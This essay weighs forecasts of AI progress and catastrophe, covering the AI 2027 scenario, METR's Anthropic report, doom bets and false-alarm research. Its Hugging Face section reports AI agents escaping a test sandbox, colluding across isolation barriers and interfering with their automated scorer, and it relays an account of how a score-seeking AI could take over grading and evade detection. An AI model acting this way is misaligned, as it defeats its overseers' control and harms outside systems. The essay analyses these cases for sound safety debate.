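Dividing the scenario's remaining time by the multiplier gives a forecast. Thescenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. January and December of that year are 21 and 32 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals become 32 and 49 months.

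| Pace | January 2027 in the story becomes | December 2027 in the story becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |

Changing the averaging method alone moves the end date by as much as 17 months. The start date also depends on which event is chosen to mark it. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding in March 2027, and counting from then instead of January moves the 65% start date to March 2028.

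The group's later readings were higher, at about 75% in July 2026 and between 70% and 90% in August. The August range puts the start between March and October 2027 and the end between April 2028 and February 2029.

All these dates assume that the multiplier stays constant, which is doubtful because the scenario depends on acceleration. For example, a scenario might have a company make one unit of progress a month for a year, then two a month once AI starts to help, so that it reaches its goal of 36 units after 24 months. If a real company manages only 0.65 units a month in the first year, its multiplier is 65%, and dividing 24 by 0.65 gives an estimate of 37 months to reach the goal. But the company will need only 26 months if AI then helps as much as in the scenario and progress jumps to two units a month, or 55 months if AI never helps.

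A constant multiplier also stretches the 11 months between the story's two dates into 17. That would be right only if whatever held AI back in 2025 also held back the AI systems doing the research in 2028. The AI Futures Project instead put its expected slowdown in computing power and research staff into its model, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It added that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to say with much confidence whether the acceleration would begin in 2027.

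### METR's report on Anthropic

By November 2026 the same group thought reality was ahead of the scenario on one important measure. Its main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 staff.

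Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main conclusions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no major bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it was not confident about the bottlenecks because its view of them had changed several times during the work.

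The interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation METR considered for this lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

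The answer also depends on when you think the acceleration began. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives figures that Anthropic published with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Growth had become 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it changed with Opus 4.6, the next major model, though the second estimate covers a much shorter period.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff polls do little to confirm this. Employees estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up isn't the whole company's. METR also warned that the index measures easily verified tasks and might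 exaggerate the real improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* expresses the same reservation about the industry-wide acceleration since 2024.

Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. METR admitted that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

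METR's independence gives its findings some credibility, since it took no payment and criticised Anthropic, its host. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "understates" the acceleration. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

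The report led many forecasters to revise their forecasts because they had expected a much smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz himself changed his forecast only slightly and thought people making big revisions should have believed the companies' earlier statements.

The 1.7-times speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from the report is the part due to AI, roughly what crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 gives. They calculated that this put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Anthropic had reached after 19 months what the story's leading company reached after 24, a multiplier of about 1.26.

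The 1.26 is compatible with the 65% from February, which averages many measures, mostly of public products and company finances, over 2025. The 1.26 comes from one measure at one company in autumn 2026, and it depends on a guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. At the low end of METR's range, most of the lead would probably disappear.

### Naam's data on real work

Two weeks after the METR report, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasters were looking at the wrong numbers. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI succeeds at the tasks their own staff give it. From these data, Naam calculates that AI has an 80% success rate on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

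Naam compares these with the 80% horizons you would expect from the models' scores on the Epoch index, where a gain of about five points has gone with a doubling of the horizon. The expected horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its 16 minutes, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its horizon. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high. Even the corrected curve reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026, about 450 times OpenAI's horizon.

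Naam acknowledges that exponential growth can close a large gap quickly. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would catch up in 20 months. His stronger claim is that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly than either the scenario or METR's trend implied.

At lower success rates, OpenAI's data look quite different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. You can fit the curve given earlier to these figures by treating the tasks as three and six hours long:

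| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 54 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 2 hours 20 minutes | About 17 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The exact values mean little, because there are only two points for each month and 17 minutes is far outside the range they cover. Still, both sides may be right about the same company, because its agents seem to have become much more likely to finish a long task without becoming reliable on short ones.

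Changes in the work may explain part of this. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If people hand over harder work as AI gets better, the success rate will understate the improvement. Success also depended on the type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

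### Which measure fits the prediction

The *AI 2027* curve was a forecast of METR's time horizon, so METR's tasks are the right ones for grading it, and data from OpenAI's offices can't show that the forecast was wrong. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* anticipated a gap between benchmarks and real work, and METR had estimated that an expert who already knows the field might do its tasks up to ten times as fast as the people it timed.

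But most people care about the curve only because it is supposed to show when AI will take over AI research, and Naam's data are more relevant to that question. How relevant they are depends on how people use the agents. Someone who can start several attempts at once and check the results gains a lot from a system that succeeds half the time. OpenAI's researchers seem to work this way, since by mid-October more than two-thirds of them were running at least four agents at once. A company that wanted to replace those researchers with agents would need far better than 80% reliability.

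METR's doubling measures speed, and it can be correct while people still do the essential work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting them, not making independent contributions. OpenAI's increase was much smaller. On its internal version of the Epoch index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the industry since late 2024.

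None of these figures shows whether AI can decide which research is worth doing. METR tried to test this with a set of harder tasks, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that performance on tasks a computer can check kept improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

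This weakness is compatible with *AI 2027*, in which even the January 2027 model is only as good as a 25th-percentile scientist at choosing experiments. It is harder to reconcile with the group's earliest new forecast, a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues explain that in the typical simulation behind that date, AI already had the research judgement of a median researcher in September 2026. METR tested public models, and Anthropic's unreleased ones may be better. Still, a model whose evaluation designs are all useless doesn't have the judgement of a median researcher, at least in that kind of work.

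### Grading your own scenario

*AI 2027* decided which predictions to grade, how to group them, which curve to use and what the starting values had been. It published a spreadsheet of the quantitative results, so readers can apply different weights. Its main choice, to group predictions instead of counting each one separately, produced a lower score than the 75% or 84% it could have reported.

The AI Futures Project's qualitative grades are more generous and harder to check. It commented on the story passage by passage but gave no count of hits and misses to support "most". It admitted that one passage, about training models to follow a written set of rules, was already true when the scenario came out. It also recorded a clear miss. The story has the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was more like zero to two months.

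Readers disputed even that correction. One objected that companies now lead in different areas, so a single lead in months may not mean anything, and that the group hadn't named the leader. The group had also marked the prediction that companies would update models "frequently" as correct, because they were releasing new versions more often. The same reader had taken "frequently" to mean retraining every day or week on the latest news, and thought the prediction deserved a B at best.

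Graders can also score a prediction by checking a proxy for what it predicted. In the scenario, AI in late 2025 could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons. The group called this "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their models' risk ratings, but both companies did so only as a precaution.

The claims about alignment, meaning whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended, are the hardest to grade. Some concern behaviour that people can see, such as the scenario's prediction that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. The group named one possible counterexample, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but couldn't say how far it counted because users had partly prompted it.

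In the same passage, the company's researchers wonder whether their model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest where somebody can check. They can't find out, because nobody can read the model's internal workings well enough. The group did not grade this, and it is hard to see what grade it could have given. In the race ending, the AI deceives everyone until it no longer needs people, so good behaviour in 2025 is as consistent with that ending as with the hopeful one.

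## Judging predictions of takeover or extinction

Neither grading a scenario's pace nor ordinary scoring can show whether an AI system will eventually turn against people. Extinction can happen at most once, so a forecaster never builds up a series of outcomes to compare with their probabilities, and nobody would be left to score the forecast if it came true. The stated chance is also often well below half, so even a worried forecaster expects most years to pass without a catastrophe.

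Forecasters normally get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. This doesn't hold for extinction, because nobody would be left to record a score if it happened. The only score anyone can record is the one for "it didn't happen", which is the stated probability squared: 0.04 for a forecast of 20%, 0.0001 for 1% and zero for 0%. A forecast of 0% therefore always gets the best recorded score, however high the real risk was, and Jensen Huang's "0%" for the world ending in 2030 will get a perfect score if humanity survives.

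A takeover is slightly easier to score, because people could survive it and notice, perhaps years late, that their governments no longer decided anything.

### How much a quiet year should change your mind

Suppose you can't decide between a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% a year and one who puts it at 1%, so you give each a 50% chance of being right. A quiet year had an 80% chance of happening if the first is right and a 99% chance if the second is. After one such year, your belief in the first forecaster should be

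$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 0.45$$

After *n* quiet years, you use 0.8<sup>*n*</sup> and 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> in place of 0.8 and 0.99. The last column below shows the average of the two forecasts, weighted by the probability you now give each.

| Quiet years so far | Belief in the 20% forecaster | Your risk estimate for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
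| 1 | 45% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 26% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 3.0% |

One quiet year is weak evidence, but a sceptic is right that quiet years add up. After 14 of them, your belief in the 20% forecaster falls below 5%. Closer forecasts take longer to tell apart. If you start undecided between Christiano's 10% for the coming year and a sceptic's 1%, and treat both as constant yearly risks, your belief in the higher figure falls to 48% after one quiet year and 38% after five.

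Your initial confidence in a forecaster matters more than the first few years of evidence. After five years without a catastrophe, someone who began 90% sure that the 20% forecaster was right should still be 76% sure, while someone who began at 10% should have dropped to 4%.

The biggest omission from this model is that the risk may rise. If the alarmed forecaster instead says 1% for the first year and doubles the figure every year, to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, you learn nothing from the first quiet year, because both forecasters gave it the same chance. After five quiet years, the alarmed forecaster still has a 43% chance of being right and puts the risk for the sixth year at 32%. Your own estimate for the next year has therefore risen from 1% to about 14%. People who fear AI takeover mostly expect this kind of rising risk, so "we've been fine so far" is a weaker reply to them than the table suggests.

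The model also counts calendar years, when it should consider how capable the AI was and how people used it. A quiet year in which companies had paused development would be weak evidence about the risk when development runs at full speed. Because the model includes only two forecasters, your estimate can never fall below 1%, however many quiet years pass. A long quiet spell could persuade you that the risk was one in a million only if the model included a forecaster who gave that figure.

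### Whether survival is evidence at all

Some people would reject the whole calculation, using the observation-selection argument. Nobody can observe their own extinction, so anyone who checks at the end of the year is certain to find that humanity survived, whether the risk was 1% or 20%. Because that observation was certain under both forecasts, it can't favour either, and your belief should stay at 50%.

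The philosopher John Leslie's firing-squad case is the best-known reply. He used it in his 1989 book *Universes* to discuss why the laws of physics allow life to exist, but it also applies well to extinction. A squad of expert marksmen fires at a prisoner, and they all miss. The prisoner could dismiss this by saying that if they hadn't missed, he wouldn't be there to wonder about it. Leslie thought this response foolish because the prisoner's survival is much more likely if the marksmen meant to miss, so he should suspect that they did.

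Another philosopher, Elliott Sober, defended the selection argument against this. He accepted that a bystander could conclude that the marksmen probably meant to miss, but said the prisoner couldn't, because he could not have observed anything else. Oddly, this implies that the two men should disagree about what happened, even though they can talk to each other, saw the same shots, and know the same facts about marksmen.

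The selection argument goes wrong by treating the existence of observers in December as something you already knew in January. In January it was the very thing in doubt. You were alive, you could consider both outcomes, and you could have written down what you would believe if you were still around at the end of the year. (This is where AI risk differs from Leslie's original subject. Nobody existed before the laws of physics and waited to see how they would turn out, so you could accept the selection argument about the universe and still reject it about next year.)

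Checking calibration leads to the same answer. Imagine 2,000 worlds, half with a 20% yearly risk and half with a 1% risk. After a year, about 800 of the risky worlds and 990 of the safer ones survive. People in the surviving worlds who put the chance that theirs is a risky one at 45% will be well calibrated, because 800 of the 1,790 surviving worlds, or about 45%, are risky. People who stay at 50% will be slightly too pessimistic.

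The selection argument does hold for another way of estimating risk, counting past disasters. After five years only about 328 of the 1,000 risky worlds survive, and all of them have a record of zero extinctions. A historian in any of them who divided zero extinctions by five years would conclude that there was no risk. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this bias the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. So survival should shift your belief between two forecasts already stated, but a record of zero extinctions doesn't show that the risk is zero.

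The selection problem applies fully only when everybody dies. An AI-caused war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so if such a war is predicted and doesn't happen, that is ordinary evidence against the prediction.

### Predictions that the same theory makes

A theory that predicts catastrophe usually also predicts earlier events, which people can check before any catastrophe happens. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. The result will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to one if it happens, and Erdil by at least 1.6 to one if it doesn't. Either result would be stronger evidence than a year without a takeover, which favours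 a 1% forecast of takeover over a 10% one by only 1.1 to one.

An intermediate prediction helps decide between rival theories only if they disagree about it. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If both come true, anyone who expected AI to stall will have been wrong. But the results would do little to decide between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027 and would hardly be surprised by them either.

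Predictions about capability also don't settle much of the argument about takeover or extinction. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how well powerful future AI would treat people, and how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice. Superintelligence could arrive on Kokotajlo's schedule and treat everyone well. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about extinction, which is another reason for caution.

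Testing the claims about control directly would be better. Christiano argues that penalising cheating can teach models to cheat more cleverly, and developers can look for that in today's models. His theory would lose support if they found a training method that removed the cheating and kept working as models became much more capable. He also expects people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow. That prediction needs a date and a test, such as whether a company's engineers can explain a sample of the changes AI made to its training code.

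Yudkowsky's theory has a sharper test. He has argued that everybody will die soon after somebody builds smarter-than-human AI, unless there are breakthroughs in safety. In a Manifold prediction market called *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether he will admit that he was wrong if advanced AI systems come to earn a larger share of world output than human workers do, and some people are still alive 24 months later. They put the chance at 46%. The admission has to be unambiguous, so the price depends as much on Yudkowsky's willingness to admit error as on AI. He could also deny that he was wrong by saying that the safety breakthroughs had happened. If everyone dies within the 24 months, the question resolves as "N/A", so traders have no reason to consider that possibility.

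### The Hugging Face incident

People also use incidents as a second substitute for scoring, and they argue most about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out through previously unknown software flaws and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had done it.

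Early accounts, including Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, described an AI looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, published in August, reached a different conclusion. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found an unauthorised way to communicate and formed teams, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. By her account, they already had a general method for extracting answers, but they had concluded that the automated scorer would check whether they had reached those answers in the intended way, so they set out to interfere with the scoring. Cotra had been wrong about the attack's scale and motive when she began investigating, and she calls the incident a major warning shot.

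Christiano thinks the incident followed much of the course that a takeover attempt would. Christiano and Wiblin's introduction to his lectures paraphrases him as saying that the agents ended up controlling the computers running their own evaluation. The two main things missing, it says, were a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he says that such incidents have caused "very small-scale harms", but that much more powerful systems, trained on a wider range of tasks, might cause irreversible ones.

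Mowshowitz describes how an AI that seeks a high score could come to seek power. If a task is hard enough, the easiest way to get a high score is to take control of the grading. The AI would then need to avoid being caught, so it might quietly compromise the whole company and keep gaining power to protect what it already controls.

The case against this reading of the incident starts with OpenAI's own statement that the models were pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal", quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. The models were being tested on hacking, and Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* notes that their instructions told them to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". On this view, a tool that OpenAI had told to hack did so, and a hole in the test environment let it reach the wrong target. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of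 AI narratives*, says the agents were not properly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server. He thinks people should not call this "cheating" or "hacking".

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Hindustan Times that this was mainly a public-relations story. He thinks OpenAI has been advertising its technology as dangerous since GPT-2 to suggest that it is powerful and worth investing in. By contrast, Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, complains in The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) that talk of "rogue" models made the matter seem less serious by distracting from what OpenAI had done.

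Gebru is right to hold OpenAI responsible, but a company can be negligent and its agents can also behave in a way that would be dangerous in more capable future AI. Thickstun's explanation doesn't account for Hugging Face's announcement, which came before OpenAI had said anything and described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents. The investigators later reported that the agents had organised themselves across barriers meant to separate them, which an instruction to hack explains much less well than it explains the hacking. Thickstun was speaking in July, before that report.

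The sceptics' best point is that the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they would have targeted governments once they had passed it. The break-in is good evidence that current agents will cross boundaries to get a high score and that a leading company failed to contain them, but it is much weaker evidence that a more capable system would go on to seize power.

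You can treat an incident the same way as a quiet year, by asking how likely it was under each theory. Suppose an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by now if the 20% forecaster is right, and a 30% chance if the 1% forecaster is right. The incident would then double the odds in favour of the 20% forecaster, which cancels out about three quiet years. Someone who thinks that agents trained to hack will always break out of badly built tests would consider the incident equally likely under both theories and wouldn't update. Neither side published such figures before July, so each can now choose numbers that suit it. They could still agree on figures for the next incident, such as agents hiding from their developer for a month after finishing their task.

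No incident could persuade someone who puts the chance of doom at exactly zero, because multiplying zero by any amount of evidence still gives zero. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcaster Prakash Narayanan says the chance of doom by 2050 is "literally zero", because AI is a game with many players and competition will stop any one system from taking control of the future. He expects far crazier things than the Hugging Face incident, and says they wouldn't change his mind. He also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded in favour of a silicon one, which some people would count as doom.

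### Bets on the end of the world

Betting seems a good way to find out what people really believe. Someone who bets on extinction couldn't collect after winning, so the optimist has to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human aims has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms, reproduced by Caplan (2017), the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth. Caplan also wins if a person ends the world by deliberately using an AI under their control.

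If you ignore interest, these look like even odds. Yudkowsky is $100 up if the world ends and $100 down if it doesn't, so he should accept if he thinks the chance of doom is above 50%. But he has the use of the money for 13 years. If *p* is the chance that he never has to repay, *r* is the yearly return on money after inflation and *T* is the number of years, the bet breaks even when

$$100 = (1-p)\,\frac{200}{(1+r)^T}, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{(1+r)^T}{2}$$

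The person who takes the money gains if the real chance is above *p*, and the person who pays first gains if it is below. In Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he describes a second bet with the same deadline. He paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who expects AI to destroy humanity soon, and will get back $500 plus inflation if it doesn't. The second bet runs for less than four years, so interest affects it much less:

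| Yearly return after inflation | Break-even chance, Yudkowsky bet (13 years) | Break-even chance, Colbourn bet (taken as 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |

At an annual return of about 5.5%, money doubles in 13 years, so the first bet breaks even if the chance of the world ending is zero. Caplan recognised this and called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought the only difference was that the bet publicly recorded two people's views.

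Sumner's question is a serious problem for inferring a probability from the odds. A believer in doom who can borrow more cheaply from a bank should do that instead of betting, since neither the bank nor Caplan will collect after the apocalypse. *Betting on bad futures*, a forum post, describes borrowing as a bet that the world will end soon and lending as a bet that it won't. Caplan says he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and thinks doomers would if they took their own view seriously. That is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom within a few years, but a much weaker one to someone who gives it a 10% chance, because they would have a 90% chance of having to repay the debt. People may also have little use for a last spending spree, or be unable to borrow much.

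Yudkowsky's reasons for betting make the odds still harder to interpret. He said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one of them against the Go-playing program AlphaGo, while Caplan kept winning his. He was jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world. The stake was also tiny for both men, and Yudkowsky said the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view.

Larger bets are easier to take seriously but require more trust that the loser will pay. In 2024, Vasco Grilo made one on the Effective Altruism Forum with Colbourn, who expected AGI within five years and put the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrived. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or a charity he chooses. Grilo put the yearly risk of human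 extinction at one in ten million. He calculated that the bet would beat investing the money if he recovered at least 60% of the promised payment, and he expected to recover about 90%. The 10% he expected to lose is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the extinction risk he believed in over the period, so the terms he would accept depended far more on his doubts about payment than on his beliefs about AI.

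Colbourn had already spent nearly a year offering similar bets on X, of up to $250,000, and had found one taker, for about $30. Having so few takers doesn't show that almost everyone agreed with him, because a stranger had no good way to make him pay, and he had been told that a contract using his house as security probably couldn't be enforced. He had no stable income, so banks wouldn't lend to him. He also wanted publicity for his warning and thought money would do more good for PauseAI in 2024 than in 2028. A critic on the forum complained that people who make bad bets for publicity make it harder to learn from anyone's bets. Colbourn denied that the bet was bad for him financially, because he gave himself about a 50% chance of never having to repay and expected his investments to more than double.

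Bets work better when they pay out on something that living people can observe. One of Caplan's readers says he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates superintelligent AI that doesn't share human aims and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he thought that outcome was less than 1% likely. The bet tests Yudkowsky's theory about what such an AI would do, whenever it arrives, but it will never pay out if nobody builds one.

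Caplan has a larger bet of this kind with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who suspects that AI will transform the economy but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. Under the terms Caplan describes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky can win $5,000 if world output grows at least fourfold by the end of 2044. Caplan decides whether this has plausibly happened, so Karnofsky is relying on him to be fair.

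## Publishing a short-deadline forecast, and what a missed date costs

A forecaster who publishes a date that then passes may lose readers' trust, and so may other people who give similar warnings. Unlike the money lost on a bet, this loss has no known size. Some people who worry about AI risk feared losing trust this way in 2023, when their warnings first got wide publicity. They worried that if dangerous AI was still decades away, then by 2028 the public would have seen AI's ordinary benefits and harms but no catastrophe, and the scientists and politicians who had spoken up would look silly just as the real danger approached.

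Lunt (2025), a programmer, has the same worry about *AI 2027*. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, he expects AI to become a major problem eventually, but not by 2027. He fears that in 2028 people will take the problem of controlling AI about as seriously as people in 2013 took the theory that the world would end in 2012.

The argument has three premises:

1. Audiences remember a forecast's date and forget its probability.
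2. When the date passes quietly, they trust the forecaster less.
3. Because they trust forecasters less, fewer of them act on later warnings, including warnings with better evidence behind them.

Forecasters should keep early dates to themselves only if the trust lost when a date is missed does more harm than the warning does good.

### What audiences remember

The press coverage of *AI 2027* supports the first premise, and so does Lunt's reaction, though he had read more than a headline. He knew that the authors gave wide margins of error and that Kokotajlo had moved his date to 2028, but he still wrote that none of this changes "the fact that they're predicting doomsday in ~2027". He compares them to a man who says he is highly uncertain about when he will die, then names the day, the minute and the second.

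Lunt also thinks that 193 pages of supporting research made the forecast look better founded than it was. He didn't read them all, but he followed one step, from AI that codes better than the best humans to AI that does research better than they do. The forecasters had listed four possibilities, with probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%, and guessed that human researchers would need no time, two years, five years and five years respectively. Lunt points out that the probabilities are all close to 25%, which is what someone who knew nothing might give each of four options. He is right that arithmetic doesn't improve a guess, but he could find the guesses only because the forecasters had published their working and not just a date.

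Audiences don't seem to keep an accurate count of misses either. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed Americans within a month of severe storms and found that they disagreed widely about what a false alarm is. A county's actual false alarm rate for tornado warnings did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. The National Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a warning turns out to be false, so people judge from what they see and hear. An AI forecaster's reputation may likewise depend less on the number of misses than on which ones get publicity.

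### Evidence from tornadoes and volcanoes

Tornado warnings are a good place to test the other two premises because there are so many of them and most are false. The usual measure is the false-alarm ratio:

$$\text{false-alarm ratio} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}}$$

Trainor and colleagues give a national figure of 74% over five years, so about three warnings in four had no tornado after them.

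Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, with other factors held constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a forecaster who has "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2011, when almost 80% of warnings there were false.

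The effect is large, but the evidence for it is indirect. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and didn't measure whether people believed the warnings. Black and Ashley, in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings*, repeat the caveat that Simmons and Sutter had no direct evidence that false alarms made warnings less credible.

Trainor and colleagues came closer by asking people what they had done after a warning. A county's false-alarm ratio predicted whether people had taken protective action, which fits the third premise. But residents of counties with more false alarms had not noticed more of them, so a conscious loss of trust may not be the reason.

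Other research is just as mixed. Trainor and colleagues list studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no cry-wolf effect, and a newer one that linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Weather Service. In the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored the warning sounds whether these were fairly reliable or not. The paper also cites a simulator study in which drivers did better with some false alarms than with perfect warnings, because they had learned not to depend on the warnings.

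People can dismiss a forecast as wrong before its deadline has passed. According to Black and Ashley, tornado warnings saved the most lives when they came 10 to 15 minutes ahead. With longer notice, more people died than with no warning, possibly because people decided the warning was a false alarm when no tornado came quickly. Critics of AI forecasts can make the same mistake, as when they accused Hinton of a failed prediction with about two decades left in his range.

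It is hard to know how much of this applies to AI. People in tornado country hear many warnings from one agency and soon learn whether each was right, whereas AI warnings come from many people, take years to expire and require a much larger response than sheltering for an hour. Black and Ashley also cite research suggesting that an isolated false alarm may do no harm.

Volcano warnings are a closer match because they are rarer and acting on them is expensive. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts false alarms with failures to warn. In 1976, officials evacuated people from around La Soufrière in the Caribbean, but the feared eruption didn't come. Later reviewers judged the evacuation justified. Failures to warn people before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism. These four cases suggest,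 but can't prove, that failing to warn people of a disaster can damage trust more than a false alarm. The same paper reports that people stop complying with alerts fastest when they take them as definite predictions, and that openness about uncertainty can keep a forecaster credible.

Polls on AI don't yet provide much evidence about how missed forecasts affect public opinion. Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Polling by David Shor, which Ajeya Cotra cites on her blog Planned Obsolescence, put optimists about AI 4.4 percentage points ahead of pessimists, with 24% unsure. Neither measures whether people believe warnings about AI, or whether a missed date would change their minds.

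### What happened to Dorothy Martin's followers

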